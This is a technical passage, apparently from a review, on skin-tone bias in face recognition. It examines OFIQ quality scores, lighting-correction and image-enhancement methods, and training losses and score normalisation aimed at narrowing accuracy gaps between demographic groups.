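A draft of the standard stated that quality algorithms "should be insensitive to demographic factors such as age, skin-tone or ethnicity". The exposure measures have trouble meeting this requirement because they use skin pixels, which may be dark due to either dim light or dark skin.

Suppose a quality check requires an average face brightness of at least 80. It would reject an accurate, well-lit picture of the darkest face in the table, which has a brightness of 55. But it would accept a picture of the lightest face taken in only a quarter of the proper light, because the brightness is still 84.

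*Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, by Kabbani and colleagues, found this kind of pattern in OFIQ. It used the Monk scale to compare scores by skin tone for 921 people in three collections. Darker skin received lower scores for dynamic range as well as brightness. In the collection with reference labels for skin tone, which included only 19 people, the scores for both measures split into a lighter and a darker group. Scores for evenness of illumination did not differ clearly by skin tone, and the measures did not differ clearly by age or gender.

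Larger collections give similar results for exposure. *Report of the Ad Hoc Group on Demographic Variability of Face Image* (Busch, Doersch and colleagues, 2024) includes NIST's results for good-quality photographs from immigration applications. OFIQ measured more underexposure in photographs of people born in East and West Africa, and more overexposure in those of people born in Eastern Europe and East Asia. According to Busch, Kibler and colleagues, later studies found strong differences by skin tone in the scores for brightness, exposure and natural colour. One of those studies used more than 100,000 operational images (Busch, 2026, *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ*).

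The evidence on the unified score is mixed. Kabbani and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between skin tones, but NIST found slightly lower scores for West Africans of both sexes and for East African women. Busch, Kibler and colleagues' dataset has colormeter readings for 80 people. In it, the middle skin tones had the highest median scores, and darker skin tones had lower, more variable scores. The groups were small, and the darkest group with any members had eight people, all men.

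That dataset also uses the same exposure settings for everyone at each light level, so the researchers acknowledge that the lower scores for dark skin may reflect unsuitable exposure instead of a fault in the software. Kabbani and colleagues consider it unacceptable for a score to vary only because of skin tone. They are right if the picture is as useful as anyone else's. But if a dark face has lost detail in standard lighting, the lower score is accurate, and the remedy is to change the light.

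*Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* measures exposure on the sclera, the white of the eye, to tell dim light from dark skin. The sclera's colour varies much less between people than skin colour does. In the paper's tests, this measure predicted recognition errors about as well as skin-based measures. But it needs open eyes and a sharp picture, since the sclera may cover only a few pixels at low resolution.

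A quality check can also disadvantage a group for reasons unrelated to light. In a small test that Busch, Doersch and colleagues describe, OFIQ counted clear glasses as covering up to about 15% of the face, although the glasses had no significant effect on match scores. A strict limit on covered area would reject people who wear glasses, and therefore more older people, without preventing any errors.

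### Low scores do not always mean failed matches

Lower quality scores for one group would be easier to justify if they reliably predicted which pictures would fail to match. Researchers test this by discarding the pictures with the lowest scores and recalculating the false non-match rate (FNMR). If a system fails to match 5% of mated pairs (two pictures of the same person), discarding 5% of the comparisons would bring the rate to zero with a perfect quality score and leave it at 5% with a useless one.

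OFIQ is one of the best tools available by this test. When NIST used it on airport webcam pictures compared with application portraits, its unified score reduced the FNMR faster than the alternatives. Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool* reports that eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the Entry/Exit System, also found that OFIQ predicted the accuracy of its matching system much better than the supplier's own quality score did.

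In 2026, researchers from DHS and the Maryland Test Facility tested OFIQ with 16 commercial recognisers and reached a much less favourable conclusion. Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases* reports that the recognisers accurately matched faces to which OFIQ gave very low scores, and that filtering out low-scoring pictures did not substantially reduce errors. In some cases, taking another picture did not significantly improve quality. The researchers thought OFIQ might still help to choose the best of several pictures. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that tests by NIST and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, also show that poor scores do not always predict failed matches.

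These findings are compatible, because a score can rank pictures well and still be of little use when failures are rare. Suppose a gate fails to recognise 100 of the 10,000 people who use it. A quality check rejects the 500 pictures with the lowest scores, which include 40 of the 100 failures, eight times as many as a random 500 would. The other 460 people must retake their pictures for no benefit. If a better recogniser misses 20 people and the check catches the same share of them, the check prevents 8 errors and sends 492 people back unnecessarily.

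A quality score for one picture also doesn't account for the picture it will be compared with. Beveridge, Phillips and colleagues question the usual assumption that good images always match each other easily in *When High-Quality Face Images Match Poorly*. A moderately dark probe may match a similarly dark reference well but a much brighter one badly.

### Fewer errors against more retakes

A quality check may burden mainly the group it is supposed to help. In this invented example, 1,000 people from each of two groups use a kiosk. The check catches half of the pictures that would fail to match, and all the retakes of those pictures succeed.

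| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed matches without the check | 10 | 20 |
| People asked for another picture | 20 | 100 |
| Missed matches with the check | 5 | 10 |

The check halves the gap in missed matches, from 10 people to 5, but 80 more people from group B have to try again. That may be a reasonable trade if a retake takes three seconds and then works, but it is a bad one if the second picture has the same light, camera and exposure limit. If half of group B's retakes fail the check again and the kiosk turns those people away, it refuses 50 people, compared with the 20 it would have failed without the check.

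The published FNMR would not include these refusals, so an operator should report retakes and refusals by group, along with the errors among accepted pictures. Average quality scores also don't show how often each group's pictures would be refused. In an invented example from Busch, Doersch and colleagues, three groups have average scores of 76.6, 89.4 and 90.2, yet a fairness index based on the Gini coefficient is still 0.95 out of 1. If each group's scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8, a minimum score of 70 would reject about 20% of the first group and less than 1% of each of the others.

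How strict a quality check should be depends on what the picture is for. A passport portrait may be used for ten years, so taking an extra minute to get it right can prevent many later errors. A picture taken at an automatic gate is used for only one comparison, so if the recogniser is accurate, the gate can usually attempt the match and take another picture only if that fails.

Refusing a picture can also do serious harm. UNHCR warns that a poor photograph may lead to a refugee being denied entry, services or protection, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR adopting biometric face image quality standard for refugee ID documents*. This is a strong reason both to take better photographs and to avoid turning someone away because software underrates pictures of dark skin. Staff should be able to correct the light and to accept a usable picture despite a low score.

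### Photographs that nobody can retake

Better lighting does not improve the photographs already in a database. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a review by Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate found a "sizeable portion" of the custody photographs taken between 2019 and 2024 unusable for forensic face recognition. Police can take a better custody photograph of someone only if they arrest that person again. Until then, they may have to compare even a good probe image with a poor reference photograph.

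Operators of surveillance cameras have little control over the light or the people being filmed. A shop owner can add lamps or choose a camera with a wider dynamic range, but passers-by do not stop for a second picture, and the camera has to use one exposure for everyone in view. Investigators often receive the footage after the event, when they can only choose which frame to use.

People who verify their identity from home use their own phones in whatever light they have. An app can ask them to face a window, and it can brighten the screen to light the face or set the exposure based on the skin. Someone with dark skin, an old phone and one dim lamp may follow every instruction and still fail the check. The service needs to offer that person another way to prove their identity, such as an appointment with staff.

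## Correcting the image after capture

Software may be able to correct a photograph that nobody can retake. The oldest corrections are fixed formulas that change pixel values, and the newest are neural networks that redraw a face under different light. Both can make a dark face easier to see, but a recogniser will not necessarily match it more accurately.

### Brightness curves

Gamma correction replaces each pixel value V with:

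V′ = 255 × (V / 255)^γ

In gamma correction, an exponent γ below 1 brightens the picture and one above 1 darkens it, while pure black and pure white stay the same. With γ = 0.5, a brightness level of 55 out of 255 becomes 118, and 160 becomes 202. Shan, Gao and colleagues proposed the method for faces in *Illumination Normalization for Robust Face Recognition Against Varying Lighting Conditions*. Software can choose the γ that brings the corrected picture closest, pixel by pixel, to a well-lit reference face. *Automatic Face Recognition from Video* (2015) describes a version that chooses a separate γ for each region of the face, which helps when one cheek is in shadow.

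A gamma curve can correct the brightness of a face without restoring its contrast. In an accurate picture, the darkest face measured in Maryland has a brightness of about 55. Raising it to 182, the middle of the range that Wu and colleagues recommend, requires a γ of 0.22. A wrinkle with a brightness of 52 is three levels darker than the skin around it before the correction. Afterward, its brightness is about 180, only two levels darker than the skin.

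Histogram equalisation spreads the pixel values across the whole scale:

V′ = 255 × (share of pixels at level V or below)

Histogram equalization resets each brightness level according to the share of pixels at or below it. If 40% of the pixels are at level 60 or below, level 60 becomes 102, which is 40% of the maximum, 255. The result depends only on the order of the pixels from dark to bright, so a picture and an evenly darkened copy of it come out the same, apart from rounding. Side lighting changes that order, because skin in shadow can be darker than an eyebrow in the light, and applying one brightness curve to the whole picture cannot undo the change.

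Local equalisation applies the same rule within a small area around each pixel. It brings out detail in shadows, but on a smooth patch of cheek it can stretch faint noise across the full brightness range. Common versions therefore limit how much they increase contrast.

### Separating the light from the face

Retinex methods treat each pixel of an image, I, as the product of reflectance, R, and illumination, L. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

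log I = log R + log L

One equation cannot give two unknowns, so the methods add an assumption. They assume that light changes gradually across a face, while eyebrows, moles and wrinkles cause abrupt changes. A blurred copy of the picture then serves as an estimate of the light:

log R ≈ log I − log (blurred I)

Suppose a mole has a pixel value of 80 and the skin around it averages 100. The log of their ratio is ln(80 / 100) = −0.22. If the other cheek gets half as much light, a similar mole there has a value of 40 against an average of 50, and the log of the ratio is again −0.22.

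The assumption fails at the edge of a sharp shadow. A lit pixel of 100 next to shadowed skin at 50 might have a local average of 75, which gives ln(100 / 75) = +0.29. This produces a false bright rim, or halo, stronger than the mole. Blurring methods that stop at sharp edges reduce the halo.

Retinex also removes much of the difference between light and dark skin. An evenly dark cheek and an evenly light one both produce values of 0, because each pixel equals its local average. The darker face remains less clear, however, because its signal was noisier and dividing by a small average amplifies that noise along with the detail.

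Tan and Triggs (2010), in *Enhanced Local Texture Feature Sets for Face Recognition Under Difficult Lighting Conditions*, combined several of these ideas in a chain that became a standard in the field. With its usual settings, it works as follows:

1. Raise every pixel value to the power 0.2, which brightens dark areas and compresses bright ones.
2. Make one slightly blurred copy and one more heavily blurred copy (Gaussian blurs with widths of 1 and 2 pixels), and subtract the second from the first. This difference-of-Gaussians filter removes both gradual shading and the finest noise.
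3. Divide by a measure of the picture's overall contrast, (mean of |I|^0.1)^10. The small exponent stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the average.
4. Repeat the division with extreme values capped at 10, then compress whatever remains with the function 10 × tanh(I / 10).

The corrected image looks like a grey relief of the facial features. A system that combined this correction with new texture measurements and a new way of comparing them verified 88.1% of mated pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 on a difficult public benchmark. Its error rate was half that of earlier published methods, but these results are for the whole system, not the lighting correction alone.

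### Results with older recognisers

*Photometric Normalization Techniques for Illumination Invariance* (Štruc, 2023) compared 15 corrections using principal component analysis, a recognition method used before neural networks. One test used photographs of ten people from the YaleB collection, with well-lit pictures as references and increasingly harsh side lighting in the probes. The other used XM2VTS, a collection of 295 people photographed in controlled light. The table shows some of the results. The error in the last column is the average of the false match rate and the false non-match rate.

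| Correction | People correctly identified in the harshest light | Error in controlled light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 8.1% |
| Gamma | 35.8% | 9.3% |
| Histogram equalisation | 53.2% | 6.6% |
| Basic Retinex | 81.1% | 10.7% |
| Basic Retinex, then histogram equalisation | 98.4% | 7.4% |
| Self-quotient image (a Retinex relative that respects edges) | 100% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic total variation | 99.5% | 14.6% |

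Guessing among ten people would be right 10% of the time, so the recogniser was almost useless in harsh light without correction. Correction greatly improved those results, but most of the Retinex-type methods increased errors on photographs that were already well lit. Štruc attributes this to the loss of gradual shading, which contains information about the face as well as the lighting. Equalising the picture afterwards restored some contrast and recovered much of the lost accuracy.

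Gamma correction even reduced accuracy in moderately harsh light, from 93.3% to 73.3%. (Štruc's text describes the effect of γ the wrong way round, so it is unclear whether the test brightened or darkened the faces.)

In 2013, Han and colleagues compared 13 corrections on a larger version of the Yale collection. According to *ALCN* (2020), the best of them reached 59.3% with Eigenfaces and 78.0% with Fisherfaces, two classical recognisers. ALCN's method, which adapts its filter to each picture, reached 70.5% and 98.6%. The choice of recogniser mattered about as much as the choice of correction.

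### Whether these formulas help neural recognisers

Early neural recognisers still benefited from correction in extreme light. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Learning Based Representation for Face Recognition* (2016) found that these systems coped well with small changes in lighting but not with the most harshly lit Yale photographs. Normalising the lighting and raising the contrast improved their accuracy. The review *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images*, apparently describing the same test, calls the improvement considerable but says accuracy stayed much lower than in good light.

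Those networks are a decade old, so their results may not hold for current ones. Correcting the direction of light may now improve accuracy very little. *Inclusive normalization of face images to passport format* (Cao, Do and colleagues, 2023) reports a test on Multi-PIE, the collection of faces photographed under flashes from different directions. The neural recogniser LightCNN identified 99.8% of people from uncorrected pictures when their heads were turned by only 15 degrees.

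A classical filter could also make recognition less accurate, because neural recognisers train mostly on ordinary photographs and a Tan and Triggs relief looks nothing like one. An operator should therefore test the filter and recogniser together, on both good and bad photographs, before using them.

None of the benchmark results above is broken down by race or skin tone. The hardest test in Štruc's comparison included only ten people, too few to measure a gap between groups.

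### Why correction cannot restore lost detail

Suppose the skin on a very dark face occupies only levels 20 to 28, and software stretches those levels to the range from 100 to 180:

V′ = 100 + 10 × (V − 20)

The face is now bright and its contrast looks normal, but the nine original levels have become 100, 110, 120 and so on up to 180, with nothing in between. The noise has grown from about one level to about ten. A mole that was two levels darker than the skin is now 20 levels darker, so the difference is still about twice the noise.

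Pixels clipped at 255, the brightest level, stay uniform under any brightness curve, so darkening an overexposed forehead only turns it into a grey patch. This limits how much correction can help light-skinned people in the MORPH mugshots. Pangelinan and colleagues counted 2,197 photographs of Caucasian women, a fifth of the total, in which at least a quarter of the facial skin was brighter than level 240. Pixels that bright have little detail left to recover, even though not all of them are fully clipped.

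The same limit applies to every correction, however sophisticated. In information theory, the mutual information between two things measures how much one reveals about the other. For a procedure that works only from the photograph, the data processing inequality states:

information about identity in the corrected image ≤ information about identity in the original image

If two people's photographs are identical, a correction procedure has no basis for treating them differently, even if it has learned about faces in general from millions of pictures. New information about the person has to come from another source, such as a second video frame or the camera's unprocessed file, which may have more than 256 brightness levels.

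Correction can still help because recognisers do not use all the information in an image. If a network's training data included few faces as dark as level 25, it may fail to use detail there that it would use at level 140. The benefit then depends on the recogniser, and it should shrink as recognisers get better at handling uncorrected dark images.

### Low-light enhancement networks

An enhancement network learns to brighten dark pictures, either from pairs of dark and bright photographs of the same scene or from rules about what a well-exposed picture looks like. Researchers usually judge the output by how closely it resembles a good photograph. *Rethinking Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026), for example, corrects brightness and colour separately and relies mainly on such measures. *Recognition-Oriented Low-Light Image Enhancement based on Global and Pixelwise Optimization* (Ono, Ogino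 and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network to improve the results of existing recognition models without retraining them. The method is not specific to faces.

There is good evidence that enhancement can help a detector find faces in the dark. In *Enhancement by Your Aesthetic* (2022), the researchers ran a detector on 500 night-time photographs. Brightening the photographs first raised its average precision, a score that falls with both missed faces and false alarms, from 15.6% to 31.3%. *Striving for Faster and Better* (2025) reports an improvement of more than 13.2%, but the researchers also fine-tuned the detector, which may account for part of it. *HLA-Face* (2021) reports that some enhancers make detection worse.

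Better detection could reduce failures to acquire at a dim kiosk, where the system is more likely to miss people with dark skin. But these scores combine everyone in the pictures, so they do not show whether enhancement narrows that gap.

Fewer studies test recognition. One of the newest is *PASDiff* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its method uses a diffusion model, a network that creates a picture by removing noise in steps. At each step, the method adjusts the picture towards a target brightness, colours estimated with a Retinex network, and the facial structure suggested by a separate face restorer.

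The researchers blurred, shrank, compressed and darkened clean portraits and added noise, then restored them with each method. They counted a match when the restored face and the clean original had a cosine similarity of at least 0.42.

| Method | Faces matched to their originals |
|---|---|
| PASDiff | 71.43% |
| Brighten with LightenDiffusion, then restore with DiffBIR | 63.96% |
| FDN, a general restoration network | 61.04% |
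| Restore with DiffBIR, then brighten with LightenDiffusion | 49.68% |

The order of the steps matters. Ni and colleagues explain that brightening first amplifies noise, which the restorer then mistakes for skin texture, while restoring first deprives the restorer of structure hidden in the dark. (They describe PASDiff's lead as over 8%, but it is 7.5 percentage points. All the percentages fit a test of 308 images, in which the lead would be 23 faces.)

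PASDiff outperforms its rivals here, but Ni and colleagues did not report how many of the dark images matched without treatment, so the test does not show that PASDiff is better than leaving the images alone. The test also compares each restored face with the photograph it came from, whereas a real system compares photographs taken on different days. The researchers added noise before darkening the pictures, so their test images are less noisy than real underexposed photographs.

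The test has no non-mated pairs, so it cannot detect an increase in false matches. Ni and colleagues also give no results by skin tone. Skin tone may affect how well this method works, because the brightness target is highest for the darkest pixels, whether they are dark because of shadow or skin tone. The Retinex colour estimate is supposed to preserve the skin's own colour, but it becomes unreliable when very little light reaches the camera.

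### Relighting a portrait

Relighting software changes the direction and colour of the light as well as its amount. *Light Up Your Face* (2026) describes two main approaches. Some networks train on photographs of people under many lamps and learn directly how a face changes with the light. Others estimate the face's three-dimensional shape and render it under new lighting. Most of this work serves photographers and film-makers. *Pixel Cube* (2026), for instance, adds artificial fill light to underexposed portraits without changing the background.

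To relight a face, software has to estimate the colour of the skin, which the photograph alone does not determine. Suppose a cheek produces 8% of the camera's maximum signal. The skin might reflect 10% of the light from a lamp at 80% of full strength, or 32% of the light from a lamp at 25%. With the lamp at full strength, the signal would be 10% in the first case and 32% in the second. Software trained mostly on images of light skin is likely to assume the second case and so make a dark-skinned person look much too light.

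Correcting the lighting in a photo can make skin tones inaccurate. *Analyzing and Improving the Skin Tone Consistency and Bias* (2024) cites work showing that methods for separating skin colour from light tend to estimate skin as lighter than it is. *SynthLight* (2025) reports that two well-known relighting systems alter skin tones, though the paper presents a competing system.

Relighting can also change the features a recogniser needs. *POLAR* (2025) acknowledges that its system's first step, which evens out the light on an unevenly lit face, may remove subtle identity cues or fine facial detail.

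*COMPOSE* (2024) tested shadow editing separately on light, tan and dark skin. Pixel errors were largest on light skin, because shadows contrast more with it, so a slightly misplaced shadow edge causes a larger error. These errors measure only how the picture looks. No published test appears to show that relighting photographs before matching narrows the gap in recognition errors between groups.

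### Rebuilding the whole face

Cao and colleagues come closest to such a test. Their system, StyleFNM, turns any photograph into a passport-style portrait with frontal light, a neutral expression and a white background. A neural network reduces the photograph to an embedding, and an image generator draws a new face from that embedding. The researchers trained the generator on about 20,000 artificial portraits, balanced by sex and skin colour.

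On Multi-PIE, StyleFNM raised LightCNN's identification rate from 2.6% to 86.2% for faces in full profile, but only from 99.8% to 100% for faces turned by 15 degrees. Most of the benefit on Multi-PIE therefore came from correcting the pose. On a harder collection of web photographs and video frames, StyleFNM raised the share of mated pairs verified at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 from 67.4% to 87.7%.

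Some of the improvement may come from the network that makes the embedding, which is also a recogniser and may handle profiles better than LightCNN does. Matching its embeddings directly would test this, but Cao and colleagues report no such comparison.

Identification rates with StyleFNM were similar across ethnic groups for heads turned up to 75 degrees, while an older system of the same kind had wider gaps. Cao and colleagues did not report rates by group for the uncorrected photographs, so it is unclear whether StyleFNM narrowed the original gap. The test also covered only 100 people, about three of them African American if the group had the same ethnic mix as the full Multi-PIE dataset.

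### How invented detail could cause false matches

A restorer fills the gaps in a poor photograph with detail typical of faces in general. A simple model shows the risk. Suppose software estimates the width of a nose from a noisy picture and tries to minimise its average squared error. If widths and noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate is:

estimate = average width + k × (measured width − average width)

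k = variance between people / (variance between people + variance of the noise)

In a clear picture, k is close to 1. If the noise variance is three times the variance between people, k is 1/4, and two strangers whose noses differ in width by 4 mm differ by only 1 mm in the corrected images. Each estimate is reasonable on its own, but both faces have moved towards the average. If the software draws them sharply, this false resemblance may raise the similarity score a recogniser gives the pair.

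Diffusion models often sample plausible details at random instead of averaging them. This preserves variety, but two dark photographs of the same person might then be corrected to show different noses, which would lower the mated score.

The risk may be greater for groups that are rare in the restorer's training data. Most of the West African faces from one image generator in Geradts's study were near-duplicates. A restorer with such a narrow range of faces could make different West African people look alike. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) found that networks that enlarge small pictures gave Black people considerably lighter skin after training on mostly White faces. Training on balanced data produced pictures closer to the originals for all groups. The study compared pictures and did not measure false matches.

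Such errors are more likely when the input is degraded. *Towards Real-World Blind Face Restoration with Generative Facial Prior* (2021), which introduced the popular restorer GFP-GAN, acknowledges that the method distorts facial details in severely degraded photographs. Dim security camera footage is often this degraded, and it is also the footage investigators are most tempted to restore.

One way to avoid guessing is to give the software other photographs of the same person. *PFStorer* (2024) takes this approach, but stresses that the person's identity must be known beforehand and warns against assuming that the method can enhance security footage for criminal investigations. If police supplied a suspect's photographs to restore an unknown face, the result could resemble the suspect because of those photographs, and a high similarity score would not be independent evidence of a match.

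## Changing the recogniser or its decision threshold

Developers can train the recogniser to work with uncorrected photographs, or keep the recogniser and change how the system uses its scores. Studies of these remedies often report accuracy gaps between groups, which studies of image correction rarely do. However, nearly all of these studies use photographs with uncontrolled lighting, so when a gap shrinks, it is unclear whether the method dealt with poor light, unbalanced training data or something else.

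### Training on varied light

The simplest approach is to train on the same faces under more kinds of light. Software can relight the training photographs or randomly change their brightness and colour, which is called augmentation. Every version of a photograph keeps the same name label, so the network makes fewer training errors if it ignores the changes.

Digitally altered images are an imperfect substitute for photographs taken in different light. Some lose so much detail that nobody could identify the person, and a network trained on them may learn to rely on clothing or image resolution.

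In *AdaFace*, Kim, Jain and Liu (2022) tested random changes to colour and brightness together with cropping and shrinking, each applied with a probability of 20%. Accuracy on poor-quality images fell from 41.00% to 40.84% with an existing training method and rose from 40.95% to 41.82% with their own. They did not test brightness separately or report results by group.

### Losses that adapt to image quality

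Their method changes the loss function used in training. In ArcFace, the network keeps a central direction for each person in the training set. If θ is the angle between a photograph's embedding and the right person's centre, and θⱼ are the angles to everyone else's, the loss is:

loss = −ln [e^(s × f(θ)) / (e^(s × f(θ)) + Σ e^(s × cos θⱼ))]

Here s is a constant, usually 64. ArcFace sets f(θ) = cos(θ + m), where the margin m is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. A photograph 40 degrees from its centre is therefore treated as if it were 69 degrees away, so training pulls it closer than correct classification alone would require.

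ArcFace uses the same margin for a clear portrait and a nearly black one. Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *MagFace*, made the margin depend on the length of the embedding, a. In one version, it rises from 0.40 at a length of 10 to 0.80 at a length of 110:

f(θ) = cos(θ + m(a)), where m(a) = 0.40 + 0.004 × (a − 10)

MagFace adds a term to the training loss that rewards long embeddings. Clear photographs end up with long embeddings close to the person's centre, while those of poor photographs can stay further away. On IJB-C, a collection of varied photographs and video frames, MagFace matched 89.26% of mated pairs at a false match rate of one in a million, compared with 85.65% for ArcFace. At a rate of one in 10,000, the two were almost equal.

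AdaFace also uses the embedding's length, rescaled to a quality value q between −1 and 1:

f(θ) = cos(θ − m × q) − m × (1 + q)

This mainly affects how much the network learns from each photograph. The derivative of f with respect to cos θ multiplies the learning signal, and is shown here for AdaFace's usual margin of 0.4.

| Angle from the person's centre | Poor image (q = −1) | Average image (q = 0) | Clear image (q = 1) |
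|---|---|---|---|
| 30° (easy) | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 60° | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 90° (hard) | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

For clear images, the multiplier is almost four times as large for the hard example as for the easy one. For poor images, it is smaller for the hard example than for the easy one, because a hard example in a poor image may be unidentifiable. After training on the same 5.8 million photographs, AdaFace missed 3.11% of mated pairs on IJB-C and ArcFace missed 3.97%.

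AdaFace could disadvantage people with dark skin if their photographs produce shorter embeddings, because it would then learn less from the difficult ones, including those that still contain enough detail. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between embedding length and a general measure of picture quality. *FunFace* (2026), which introduces a newer loss of this kind, also compares embedding length with estimates of how useful each picture is for recognition.

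The main results for MagFace and AdaFace are not broken down by group, but in a 2026 study, Linghu and colleagues trained networks with ArcFace and with AdaFace on BUPT-Balancedface and tested them on RFW. AdaFace matched 78.3% of mated pairs and ArcFace 74.1%. The Gini coefficient for missed matches, where 0 means equal rates across groups, was slightly lower with AdaFace (0.12) than with ArcFace (0.13).

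The coefficient for false matches was much worse, at 0.94 compared with 0.64. But all the RFW values in the study are consistent with a total of only about 11 false matches across the four groups. A coefficient of 0.94 results when 10 of the 11 fall in one group. That total is too small to show whether AdaFace widens the gap.

### Restoring features from dim images

Huang and Chen proposed in 2022 to restore the features of a dim image, the numbers inside the network, rather than the picture itself. In its simplest form, such a method trains on pairs of dim and well-lit images of the same face and minimises the distance between the restored features and the well-lit ones:

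loss = ‖restored features of the dim image − features of the well-lit image‖²

This avoids generating a realistic face image, which the recogniser does not need. But like image correction, it cannot recover lost detail and may make strangers' features more alike. A fair test would therefore need non-mated pairs from each group as well as mated ones.

### Hiding group membership or adapting to it

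Gong, Liu and Jain (2019), in *Jointly De-biasing Face Recognition and Demographic Attribute Estimation*, tried to remove information about sex, race and age from the embedding. Their system, DebFace, trains classifiers to predict these attributes while training the embedding to reduce the classifiers' accuracy to chance. But a new classifier could still predict race from the embedding with 62% accuracy, down from 90%, and sex with 73%, down from 95%.

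The researchers trained DebFace on a large web collection and tested it on a mixture of other datasets. The standard deviation of accuracy between racial groups fell from 5.49 to 3.70 points. Accuracy here is the area under the curve, which does not depend on one threshold. On IJB-C, however, the share of mated pairs matched at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 fell from 92.9% to 89.5%. Sex and ancestry help to distinguish people, and without that information a larger share of the system's false matches were between people from different groups.

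Gong and colleagues could not control image quality or capture conditions in their photographs, and they suggest that these may explain part of the remaining gap.

A year later, the same three researchers took the opposite approach in *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier* (Gong, Liu and Jain, 2020). Software estimates a person's group, and some layers of the network then use different filters for each group. An additional loss encourages the embeddings of each person's photographs to have the same spread in every group. The researchers trained the network on BUPT-Balancedface and tested it on RFW.

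| Version | White | Black | East Asian | South Asian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 96.18% | 93.98% | 93.72% | 94.67% | 94.64% |
| Adaptive, dataset's group labels | 96.20% | 94.77% | 94.87% | 94.98% | 95.21% |
| Adaptive, estimated labels | 96.27% | 94.40% | 94.32% | 94.77% | 94.94% |
| Adaptive, random labels | 95.95% | 93.10% | 94.18% | 94.82% | 94.50% |

The gap narrowed because results improved for the other groups and stayed the same for White faces. The paper reports that the standard deviation between groups fell from 1.11 to 0.58, but the first figure is 0.96 when calculated with the formula used for the second. With estimated group labels, the standard deviation was 0.79, so mistakes in estimating the group removed more than half of the improvement.

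### Pushing similar strangers apart

Both methods are now several years old, and the accuracy figures on RFW hide differences in false match rates at a shared threshold. Linghu and colleagues' August 2026 study addresses those false matches directly. ArcFace compares each photograph with the centres of people in the training set, whereas a deployed system compares two photographs. Their method, DeSCon, adds a loss based on pairs of photographs. For a photograph a and another photograph p of the same person, this loss is:

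pair loss = −ln [e^(s × cos(a, p)) / Σ e^(s × cos(a, x))]

The sum runs over other photographs of the same person and a selection of strangers. The loss is low when a is close to p and far from the strangers. Because of the exponentials, the most similar strangers have by far the largest effect, and they are the ones that cause false matches. In the DeSCon-Hard version, the selection is the 10 most similar strangers from the same ethnic group. The method needs group labels for training, but not when the system is in use.

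The table compares DeSCon-Hard with ArcFace alone after training on BUPT-Balancedface. Each cell gives ArcFace's result and then DeSCon-Hard's.

| Test set and network | Mated pairs matched | Gini coefficient, false matches | Gini coefficient, missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFW, 50 layers | 74.1% → 74.7% | 0.64 → 0.58 | 0.13 → 0.12 |
| RFW, 100 layers | 75.4% → 75.8% | 0.88 → 0.64 | 0.16 → 0.13 |
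| BFW, 50 layers | 76.6% → 77.4% | 0.44 → 0.42 | 0.20 → 0.18 |
| BFW, 100 layers | 78.0% → 79.9% | 0.64 → 0.34 | 0.22 → 0.19 |
| VGGFace2, 50 layers | 87.0% → 87.2% | 0.79 → 0.77 | 0.13 → 0.12 |
| VGGFace2, 100 layers | 87.9% → 88.0% | 0.87 → 0.80 | 0.14 → 0.14 |

DeSCon-Hard does better in every comparison, including the last one if the values are left unrounded, and overall accuracy did not fall. But the size of the improvement in false matches is very uncertain. On RFW, the change from 0.64 to 0.58 could come from one false match occurring in a different group. The BFW values are consistent with a total of about 27 false matches across eight groups, and the largest improvement there would require at least four of them to occur in different groups. Even after that improvement, the coefficient of 0.34 is far from equality.

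Linghu and colleagues also retrained an earlier method, MixFairFace, which mixes the features of different people during training and needs no group labels. With the 50-layer network, it had the lowest coefficient for missed matches on RFW (0.09), meaning the narrowest gap between groups. But on IJB-C it matched only 73.4% of mated pairs, compared with ArcFace's 90.9%.

### Adjusting scores by group

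Retraining a recogniser means computing new embeddings for everyone in the database. Score normalisation avoids this by changing only the scores. In *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues, 2024), one version measures the average μ and standard deviation σ of non-mated scores within each group, then replaces a score s with:

s′ = (s − μ) / σ

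A single threshold z on the new scale is the same as a separate threshold of μ + zσ for each group on the old scale. If non-mated scores average 0.10 in one group and 0.15 in another, both with a standard deviation of 0.10, then z = 3 corresponds to thresholds of 0.40 and 0.45.

The researchers tested several versions with five existing recognisers. One version calculates μ and σ for each reference image by comparing it with images of other people from the same group. They measured its effect on VGGFace2 with a number that combines two ratios, one for false matches and one for missed matches, each comparing the worst-served ethnic group with the average. This number equals 1 when all groups are equal. It fell for four recognisers, in one case from 4.01 to 1.36, and rose from 1.84 to 2.16 for the other. The share of mated pairs matched changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for four recognisers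 but fell by 0.9 points for the weakest.

In these tests, gaps in false matches narrowed while gaps in missed matches widened. The method aligns only non-mated scores, so a group that also has low mated scores gets a stricter threshold and more missed matches. Versions that also used mated scores gave less consistent results.

Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020), in *Post-comparison mitigation of demographic bias in face recognition using fair score normalization*, avoid group labels. They sort embeddings into 100 clusters of similar faces and find the threshold that gives each cluster an FMR of 1 in 1,000. For images i and j, the adjusted score is:

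s′ = s − ½ × [(tᵢ − t) + (tⱼ − t)]

Here tᵢ and tⱼ are the thresholds for the two images' clusters, and t is the overall threshold. If t is 0.6 and both images come from clusters with a threshold of 0.3, a score of 0.4 becomes 0.7 and the system declares a match.

With the older recogniser FaceNet on the MORPH mugshots, the rate of missed matches fell from 3.64% to 1.53% for women and from 0.59% to 0.31% for men. On ColorFeret, a collection with varied poses and lighting, it fell from 31.8% to 25.5% for Asian people but rose from 10.9% to 12.8% for White people. The gap on ColorFeret therefore narrowed partly because results got worse for the group that had done best.

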